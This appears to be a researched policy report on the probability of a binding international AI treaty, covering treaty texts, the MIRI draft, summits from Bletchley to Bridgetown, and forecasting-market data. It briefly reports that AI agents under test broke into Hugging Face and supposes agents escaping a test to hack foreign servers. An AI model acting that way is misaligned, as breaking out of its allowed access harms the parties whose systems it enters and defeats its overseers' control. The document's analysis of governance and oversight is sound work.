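# How likely is a binding global agreement on AI? Forecasts from 2023 to 2026 and what they imply for catastrophic risk

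## What counts as binding global coordination, and how to read a forecast of it

A binding global agreement on artificial intelligence would be a treaty in which states accept legal limits on how they, and the companies on their territory, develop or use AI. No such treaty yet limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Forecasting platforms, prediction markets, survey teams and individual researchers have all estimated the chance of one. Anyone assessing the total risk of catastrophe from AI also needs such an estimate, however rough, because a treaty that halted or slowed frontier development would affect many sources of risk at once. People who expect a catastrophe often argue that it could happen in many separate ways: AI systems could escape human control, terrorists could use engineered pathogens, one side could start a war because it fears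 the other's AI, or a small group could seize power permanently. Preventing one of these would leave the others possible, but all of them depend on more capable systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt mainly to prevent an AI takeover, but adds that it would also help against misuse, mass unemployment and instability between states, so people who don't fear a takeover might support it anyway.

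### Seven outcomes that can all pass for an agreement

Governments can do at least seven different things that a newspaper might call an agreement on AI. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | What governments have done |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | Officials meet to talk about AI and owe each other nothing |
| Joint declaration | They publish a shared text of principles or worries |
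| Incident channel | They open a line for warning each other of accidents or attacks that involve AI |
| Non-binding agreement | They promise specific conduct, without any obligation under international law |
| Signed treaty | They sign a legal text, which shows intent |
| Treaty in force | Enough of them have ratified (given their consent to the obligations), and the obligations now apply |
| Strong regime | A treaty in force limits frontier development, includes both the US and China, and has verification and enforcement |

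The rows are ordered by strength. States can skip some, and a hotline between two capitals may exist for decades without leading to anything further. Still, people who want the last row tend to expect states to reach it in steps. *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) short guide to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, starts with a joint US–Chinese commitment not to use AI for such things as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The next steps are secure channels between senior officials, voluntary disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. Only then do the two countries negotiate limits, test the verification together and turn the result into a treaty.

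Each condition that a forecaster adds can only remove cases. Every strong regime is also a treaty in force, and some treaties in force are not strong regimes, so the strong regime cannot be the likelier of the two. The drop can be steep. Take some invented numbers: a 50% chance that states sign some binding AI treaty by a given year, a 60% chance that a signed treaty also enters into force by then, a 40% chance that a treaty in force includes both the US and China, and a 25% chance that a treaty with both of them inside caps frontier development and verifies the cap. The product is 3%. A forecaster who says 50% and a forecaster who says 3% may hold exactly the same view of the world. (Each factor has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. Washington and Beijing would hardly go to the trouble of a joint treaty about chatbot labels, so the last factor might deserve to be well above 25%.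 It still cannot exceed 100%.)

Readers can seldom tell from a headline which row of the table applies. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2024, was about a real treaty, but no state had signed it yet and its text sets no cap on frontier AI. Members of the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as reported in The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. That resolution doesn't belong in any row, because a parliament asked for a treaty but no government committed to anything.

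### A binding treaty without a cap: the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Anyone reading a forecast question about "an AI treaty" that sets no further conditions therefore has to decide whether this convention counts.

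On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Ten signed on the first day, including the US, the UK and the EU. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Albania was the most recent, in June 2026. China is not on the list. The only ratification is the EU's, on 15 May 2026, and the database gives no date for entry into force.

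Under Article 30 (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from states such as Norway, Ukraine or the UK. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. Had all four ratifications arrived on the day after the Dutch entry, that date would have been 1 February 2027. By late October, any forecast that gave the convention a chance of applying by the end of 2026 was therefore wrong.

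The Hungarian business outlet Portfolio's article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) (roughly, "Easy to sign, harder to keep") draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain why ratification has been slow. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", because it has the form of hard law but for now works mostly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting it when they sign, while ratification requires parliamentary votes, legal reviews and perhaps new statutes. Entry into force would also set up a Conference of the Parties, a standing forum that could not punish anyone but could in time develop common expectations that limit how freely governments regulate. The EU had an easier time because its AI Act could already carry out most of the obligations. Portfolio notes that signing still has some legal weight, since Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law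 of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the object and purpose of what it signed.

Even if the four ratifications come, very little would change for a company that trains frontier models. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a new frontier model is that sort of research. The convention also excludes national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report from the Global Public Policy Institute, expects the exemption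 of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

The closest thing to a limit is Article 16, which only requires each party to assess for itself whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. It does not address how large or capable a system may become. Supervision is domestic. Parties report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, settle disputes by negotiation, and can leave on about three months' notice.

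China cannot sign the convention, which is open only to member states, the EU and the outside states that helped to draft it. Article 31 allows the organisation to invite other states only after the convention enters into force, and only if all existing parties with a seat on the organisation's Committee of Ministers agree. The convention may help protect human rights, which is its purpose, but it is very unlikely to lead to a strong regime.

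### What a strong regime would contain: the MIRI draft

No existing treaty fits the other end of the table, so this report uses a draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a US nonprofit which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft has fifteen articles, with notes on precedents from arms control. Readers can use it as a checklist even if they entirely reject MIRI's outlook.

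Membership starts with the US and China, which form an Executive Council. Other countries join over time, and a technical body does the daily work. Scher and colleagues explain the choice of these two countries with estimates from 2025 that a US pause alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement against anyone else, might last perhaps a couple of years. A "global" agreement need not include every country. In a separate post, MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could make the ban effective even if some countries stayed out.

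The limits apply to the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. For further training of existing models, the ban begins at 10^23. These limits are low relative to existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art when the team wrote the draft, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the proposed maximum.

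A fixed cap on computation becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Over five years that compounds to a factor of 243, so a training run just under the cap would then achieve what takes more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, though Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea.

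The draft bases verification on chips because they are expensive, specialised and made in very few factories. Within 120 days of entry into force, each country must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities declared to the technical body. This threshold fits the ban on large runs, because 16 such chips need about a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and so about two years for a run at the banned level. Countries must update their chip registers at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. For a monitored run, US and Chinese inspectors must both be physically present and both approve in writing. The draft also provides for short-notice "challenge" inspections and whistleblower protection, and the US and China each commit to using their own intelligence services to check compliance.

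Enforcement begins with sanctions and visa bans. If other means have failed, according to MIRI's summary of Article XII, states may carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. A state must give twelve months' notice to withdraw, and the other states may use that time to ensure the departing state keeps no capacity to build superintelligence.

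The Executive Council approves challenge inspections and acts only by consensus, so on the face of Article III, either of the two founding powers could hold up an inspection of itself. The other would then have only its own intelligence and the threat of what it might do with the findings. That probably still counts as "verification and enforcement", since arms control between Washington and Moscow has relied on something similar. But if a forecasting question uses those words without defining them, people could dispute whether this agreement qualifies.

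The draft is also stricter than the definition in the table. A treaty with a ceiling a hundred times higher would still count as a strong regime if both countries joined and inspectors checked compliance. The chance of a strong regime is therefore at least as high as the chance of something like the MIRI text, and possibly much higher. Scher and colleagues give no probability. They write that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and they hope it may appear once leaders understand the danger.

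### Where the numbers come from

Most running forecasts of these outcomes come from two types of platform. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, volunteers enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. The site takes each person's latest forecast, gives recent ones more weight, and displays the median (the value with half the weight on either side) as the community prediction.

A prediction market gets its probability from trading rather than from an average. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 7 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 15% expects to gain by buying, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 2% bets the other way, which pushes the price down. The price at which the two sides balance is treated as the probability, here 7%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money.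 Manifold uses play-money tokens, so traders risk little except their standing on the site.

Both types of platform need resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a question counts as Yes or No. Forecasters predict whether those criteria will be met. The Council of Europe convention shows how much the criteria can affect the answer. Imagine three questions about the end of 2026. "Will the US sign a binding international treaty on AI?" would have resolved Yes on the day the convention opened for signature. "Will such a treaty be in force?" would resolve No because the convention is four ratifications short. "Will the US and China both be parties to a treaty that caps the training of AI models?" concerns a very different agreement. All three could carry the title "International AI treaty by 2027?", so a reader given only the title and the percentage can't tell which outcome was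 forecast.

A community prediction based on few answers can change sharply when a few more people respond. If nine people answer 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40%, the median is 5%. If two more people then answer 30%, the median doubles to 10% (ignoring the extra weight for recent answers), even though nothing has happened in the world. Among nine hundred people, the same two answers would hardly move it. Respondents also choose themselves, and those who answer a question on AI treaties may well care more about AI risk, or know more about it, than others do.

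Thin trading similarly makes a market's price less reliable. When few people are trading, a single small bet can move the price by several points, and the price stays there if no one else is watching. The site may also display a price that no trader has offered, for example one between a best offer to buy at 3 cents and a best offer to sell at 12. Real-money markets have the same problems unless enough people think the question is worth betting on.

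Distant resolution dates are the worst problem, at least for markets. Suppose a contract on a strong regime by 2036 trades at 8 cents when the true chance is 2%. A trader who sees the error can buy the opposite side for 92 cents and get back an average of 98 cents ten years later, a return of about 0.6% a year. A savings account pays more, so the trader leaves the error alone, and prices for unlikely, distant events can stay too high for years. The effect is smaller on platforms that pay interest on open positions. Metaculus ties up no money, but a forecaster who will learn the answer in 2036 has little reason to revisit the question this month, so many of the forecasts behind an old median may be out of date.

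The date also changes what a percentage means. If the hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens given that it has not happened yet, is a steady 2%, the chance is about 8% within four years and about 38% within twenty-four. Forecasts of 8% by 2030 and 38% by 2050 can thus express the same opinion, but a reader who sees only the percentages will think the second forecaster is more optimistic. Forecasters usually choose a hazard rate by starting from a base rate, which is how often or how fast comparable events have happened before, and then arguing about which events are comparable.

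Some forecasts are conditional on another event. MIRI suggests that an alarming crisis or a near miss might prompt governments to act quickly, and a forecaster who agrees could put the chance of a strong regime at 40% if a major AI disaster occurs. If the same forecaster puts the chance of the disaster at 10%, and the chance of a regime at 2% if no disaster occurs, the overall probability of a regime is just under 6%. Quoting the 40% as the chance of a treaty would overstate this forecaster's estimate about sevenfold.

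## What governments did, from the Bletchley summit to December 2026

In the three years after the first AI summit, governments signed one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe convention, and many weaker texts. Forecasters who revised their estimates then were mostly reacting to the weaker texts. The table places the main events on the scale from dialogue to a strong regime.

| Date | Event | Outcome | US | China |
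|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joint declaration | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Dialogue | Took part | Took part |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Joint declaration | Signed | Did not sign |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention opens | Signed treaty | Signed | Not eligible |
| Nov 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions | Joint declaration | Agreed | Agreed |
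| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | Joint declaration | Did not sign | Signed |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Joint declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Sept 2026 | G20 Carolina Principles | Joint declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Joint declaration | Not among first signatories | Not among first signatories |
| Sept 2026 | US–China dialogue and alert channel | Dialogue, plus a promised incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
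| Nov 2026 | Paris Call | Non-binding agreement | Treasury secretary attended | Not among listed participants |
| Nov 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Dialogue (nothing in writing) | Agreed | Agreed, by the US account |
| Nov 2026 | Bridgetown call | None (an appeal by the hosts) | No known commitment | No known commitment |

### A shared warning, 2023–2024

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. The signatories warned that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They made modest commitments to study the risks together, develop policies at home and keep meeting, and left each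 government free to regulate in its own way. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

The US and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about US restrictions, and the two delegations issued no joint text.

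A week later, at the second summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement that went further than Bletchley in one respect, because the ministers wanted to identify thresholds beyond which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without proper safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign. Companies made the most specific promises in Seoul. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI from Beijing, pledged to publish safety frameworks and to hold a model back if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The table omits this pledge because no state made it.

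President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office. Both governments stated in writing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific point about AI that Washington and Beijing had agreed on so far. It required little of either government, because neither had shown any wish to give the decision to a machine and neither offered the other a way to check compliance. The statement can be classed as a declaration if it is read as a principle, or as a non-binding agreement if it is read as a promise.

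### Paris, February 2025

The third summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. The French hosts, with India as co-chair, had replaced "safety" in the name with "action". The closing text was the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), on sustainable and inclusive AI "for people and the planet". Its priorities were access for poorer countries, openness, ethics, jobs, energy use and competition between firms.

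The Bletchley signatories had started from the dangers of frontier models, but the Paris text has only a short passage on safety. Its signatories commended the two earlier summits for their work on safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. In diplomatic drafting, "noted" is one of the weakest ways to acknowledge a commitment. The text does not mention catastrophic harm or include the thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had wanted ready for Paris.

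Roughly twice as many countries signed the Paris summit's declaration on AI as had signed at Bletchley. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China, France and India among the signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, a Czech report, puts the number at 61. Both report that the US and the UK did not sign.

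US vice president J. D. Vance explained the American position in a speech at the summit. Aktuálně.cz reports that he asked for regulation that supports the technology, and that he expected no new industrial revolution if governments stopped developers from taking risks. He offered partnership to everyone in the room, but warned that the US would act against authoritarian states that tried to use AI against American interests. Also in Paris, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for the EU.

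The United States had objected to regulation, but Britain gave a different reason for refusing. Its government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Officially, then, Britain wanted a more serious text. It also had an obvious interest in staying close to the United States, so it's hard to know how much weight the official reason deserves. Still, a forecaster who treated the two refusals as a joint rejection of safety would have overestimated how far opinion had turned.

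### Rival programmes, July 2025 to July 2026

The US and China set out their positions three days apart in July 2025. On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". The plan called for exporting American AI to allies, tightening controls on chips and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It also called for federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so the administration still cared about dangerous capabilities but objected to foreigners having a say in what to do about them.

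At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and his government published its own action plan for global governance. The proposals mainly covered common standards, shared infrastructure and help for developing countries. They set no limit on what AI anyone may train, so even full American acceptance would have left the world well short of a strong regime. At the same conference a year later, on 17 July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, as Asia Times (2026) reports.

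The disagreement was open at the UN in September 2025. On 22 September, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. No government had committed to the red lines, so the table leaves them out, as it does the European Parliament's resolution. By late November 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines, and the UN's newest proposal was for 2027.

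When Xi met Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025, he listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could work together, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) could not establish how the White House had responded.

At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration. The US and the UK were back among them, and China endorsed it again. They could all sign because the declaration required almost nothing of them. Its initiatives were voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Macron's speech had the same emphasis. Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026) summarises it as a tribute to India's digital infrastructure, with the example of a Mumbai street vendor who could not open a bank account ten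 years earlier and now takes instant payments by phone.

The number of signatories roughly tripled from Bletchley to New Delhi, but they wrote less and less about the risk that had brought them together. None of the texts contained any part of a strong regime (a limit, a way to check it, a penalty), so the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress toward one.

Relations between the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, warmed slightly in spring 2026. After Trump's state visit to China in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, calls it the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. The previous talks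 were held in Geneva in May 2024, more than two years before the planned September date.

### September 2026: the G20 and the UN

Two groups of governments moved in opposite directions on AI in September. The US, which held the presidency of the G20 (the group of the world's largest economies), acted first. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press the members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Within weeks, all the members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles at a technology meeting in North Carolina. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes these as non-binding guidelines under which governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid new regulatory bodies and consider what is lost by delaying a useful product.

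These principles are hard to place in the table. They count as a joint declaration endorsed by both the US and China, but a government that followed them would not help build the technical body or the inspectorate that a strong regime needs. China's endorsement is also odd, because it had proposed a new AI organisation of its own a year earlier. It can argue that the organisation is meant for cooperation and isn't a regulator, but more likely it thought it had little to lose by endorsing non-binding guidelines.

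The second group formed around Finland and Norway. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

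That institution would supply some of what the MIRI draft assigns to its technical body, and no earlier group of leaders in this record had asked for as much. The appeal's weakness is the verb "explore", because a government can explore for years. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal creates no agency and defines no thresholds, and that the US, China, Britain and France did not sign. The Future of Life Institute, a US group that campaigns for limits on AI, counted 22 countries, but the 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since two were Finnish. More countries joined later. In November, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, put the number at 32 states and the Commission, according to *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, a page on the news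 aggregator Head Topics.

The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address on 22 September. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A day later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing and better disclosure of incidents. This account comes from *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement by the Future of Life Institute's president. He demanded measures that each country could take without waiting for a treaty: licences for developers, criminal liability for executives, a halt to the most dangerous research, and the exclusion of companies that fail basic safety requirements.

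Britain's leader, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker and said it would use its G20 presidency to mediate a global AI agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report for this. It is still unclear what kind of agreement he meant, and the resulting text could fall anywhere from the second row of the table upwards.

### The dialogue and incident channel, 25–26 September 2026

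Xi arrived in Washington on 24 September. At the White House he said that the two countries had the ability and the duty to keep AI under human control. Trump had said beforehand that AI would be a major topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. He had earlier called warnings of catastrophe a hoax.

The White House published the results on 25 September. The United States and China had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump dislikes the word "artificial") to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange was due by November. They also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to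 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that nobody knows what each side would have to tell the other.

Without an agreed definition, the two governments might disagree about whether an incident calls for using the channel. If agents from an American laboratory escaped from a test and broke into servers in Shanghai, Washington might treat this as a company's problem, while Beijing might suspect an attack. A channel helps most in this situation, but only if the Americans think they should use it before the Chinese find out for themselves. At talks before the summit, Stan reports, the US had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. Under that proposal, the government with the most reason to keep quiet would decide whether an incident qualified.

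Both governments confirmed the channel on 26 September. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which is not specific to AI. Trump told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was leading China by at least a year and had no interest in opening up its technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Kratsios, who had spoken for the US at the Security Council a year earlier, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

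MIRI lists several steps toward its proposed treaty. The September agreement delivers part of the second step (secure channels) but not the first (a joint commitment). The later steps require each side to reveal what its laboratories are doing, which Trump ruled out the same week he agreed to the channel.

### November 2026: Paris, Shenzhen and Bridgetown

Macron returned to the subject of AI safety on 9 November, when he brought together about fifty participants in Paris and by video link. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (ABC Color, 2026), which draws on the French presidency's communiqué, reports that they included leaders of eight countries, among them Britain, Canada and Japan; the US treasury secretary; executives of seven AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The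 meeting ended with the Paris Call, which the French presidency describes as the first declaration to gather commitments from companies for an international response to the risks of the most advanced models.

The Paris Call's promises are much more specific than those of February 2025. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models, with special attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control. They will publish all but the sensitive results in a shared public repository. Developers will let qualified outsiders examine their systems and will set up ways to shut them down. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers and have undertaken to clarify who is liable when harm crosses borders. The promises are voluntary, but they concern conduct, so the Paris Call qualifies for the row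 for non-binding agreements. According to the communiqué, the US treasury secretary was present, but this does not mean that he signed. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. Shortly before Macron's count, Gill had given the figures as 17 states and 10 developers.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the dialogue with China to include sharing good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He still described the alert channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. His speech also included a warning to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing testing methods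 would be useful, and verifying an agreement would require them, but the two governments could compare tests for years without accepting any limits.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI. Rediff (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second statement is narrower than the first, so a drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would violate the first but perhaps not the second.

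VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's official summary mentions greater cooperation on AI. Neither side announced a major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before the talks.

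The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, since it includes ordinary weapons as well as nuclear ones, but it is much weaker in form. Both governments put the 2024 statement in writing, so either could quote it to the other. The public evidence for the 2026 understanding is one American official's account of a conversation. A forecasting question that required a published agreement on military AI should not resolve Yes on that basis.

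At the same summit, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said that "we have to watch it". He has also said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. These positions are consistent if he wants to avoid accidents while keeping full freedom to develop AI. That would allow alerts and talks but rule out a treaty with inspectors.

Guterres made a last attempt before the end of his term in December. On 23 November he and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown by calling on UN members to start talks on a framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times reports that he wanted it in place by 2027, with independent oversight. The framework would cover safety tests, standards and transparency, and require developers to report serious incidents across borders. In his opening speech he ruled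 out a single model for all countries but asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

Even a completely successful summit would not produce a binding agreement. Gill, who helped to organise it, explained beforehand that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that countries would use it to build their own safety institutions. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls the closing text a political appeal without fixed funding and finds no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. The organisers had excluded military AI, although Guterres repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons. Negotiators in Geneva had just given themselves until 2028 to negotiate on those weapons.

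Two leaders proposed stronger measures in Bridgetown. Mottley wanted AI companies to pay if their agents hack a bank in Barbados, and wanted any government that buys an AI system to have the right to switch it off. Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A company can ignore a voluntary text without losing anything, but it would lose customers if several rich markets shut it out. Governments could set such a condition through national law without American consent, but this would still fall short of a strong regime because it would not limit either the US or China.

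The G20 leaders will next meet in December 2026, at Trump's golf club in Florida. The formal adoption of the Carolina Principles is on the agenda, and Trump and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time this year. If the leaders adopt the principles, Burnham will have to start seeking a global agreement with a group that has just formally opposed creating new AI regulators.

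## What forecasting platforms and prediction markets say

Forecasters and traders have estimated the probability of most outcomes between a dialogue and a strong regime. The best-supported estimate for an agreement that would restrain frontier AI is 9%. This was the Metaculus community prediction in June 2026, from 144 forecasters, for a US–China agreement to limit frontier development before 2029. Smaller groups have given much higher probabilities for looser or later outcomes, up to 50% for a signed treaty before 2040. All these forecasts date from August 2025 to July 2026, before Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue in September and before the November meetings in Paris, Shenzhen and Bridgetown.

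Nearly all of these questions are on Metaculus and Manifold. In an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket published by Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus counted dozens of AI markets, which had drawn $25 million on questions such as which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Good Judgment Open, a site where volunteers forecast world events, posted a related question, *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025), but it was about tariffs and export controls and ran for only two weeks. The AI questions on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* in December 2025 included some on American legislation and chip exports, which are also only loosely related to a treaty.

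### A channel for talking about AI

On 11 May 2026, just before Trump's state visit to China, Polymarket opened a set of contracts on what he would announce by 22 May. Traders bet on one of the weakest outcomes, a "U.S.-China AI Safety Channel". That contract would resolve Yes if Trump or his administration announced a communication channel, a dialogue or some other formal mechanism on AI safety, AI risk or AI governance. Hints and continuing negotiations would not count, but the channel did not have to be running by the deadline, so a firm promise to hold talks would have been enough. Polymarket would rely mainly on official American information, though it could also use a consensus of credible reporting.

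On 13 May, the day Trump left for Beijing, the contract in Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit* on whether he would announce a US-China AI safety channel was priced at 47%, on $151 of trading. Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel*, a data page for the same contract, showed only $72, from seven traders who had made 11 transactions. The price may have reflected very little opinion about AI. Two other contracts in the set, on a trade board and on export controls, stood at 47% and 49%, and when hardly anyone has made an offer, the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell can easily land near 50%. Traders did have some reason for optimism. According to *China, US launch AI dialogue*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, the official People's Daily had just described AI safety risks as a challenge that China and the US share.

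The summit ended on 15 May. Around 18 May, one copy of the market showed Polymarket traders at 6% on $10,075, and another showed them at 8% on $11,807. The simplest explanation for the fall is that the leaders had met and the White House had announced no AI channel. The contract on the trade board had meanwhile gone to 100%.

An analysis in Asterisk gives little support for trusting the later price more, even though seventy times as much money had been traded by then. It covered 6,797 markets that might be useful to someone, selected from about 194,000, and found that more trading went with greater accuracy only among markets that lasted 90 days or longer. This contract lasted eleven days. Even its later volume was small. The median market on a policy outcome drew about $30,000 by late 2025, and the author considers the $8,000 average of Kalshi's early COVID markets too low to be credible.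 One of those markets, on German case numbers, traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and then resolved Yes.

A large trading volume can also be misleading, because it includes all trading since the market opened. On 12 May, BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, which copies Polymarket's data, showed a 27% probability and $98,100 in total trading. Three weeks later, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed the same contract at 9% and $99,000, so the price had fallen by two thirds on roughly $1,000 of new trading.

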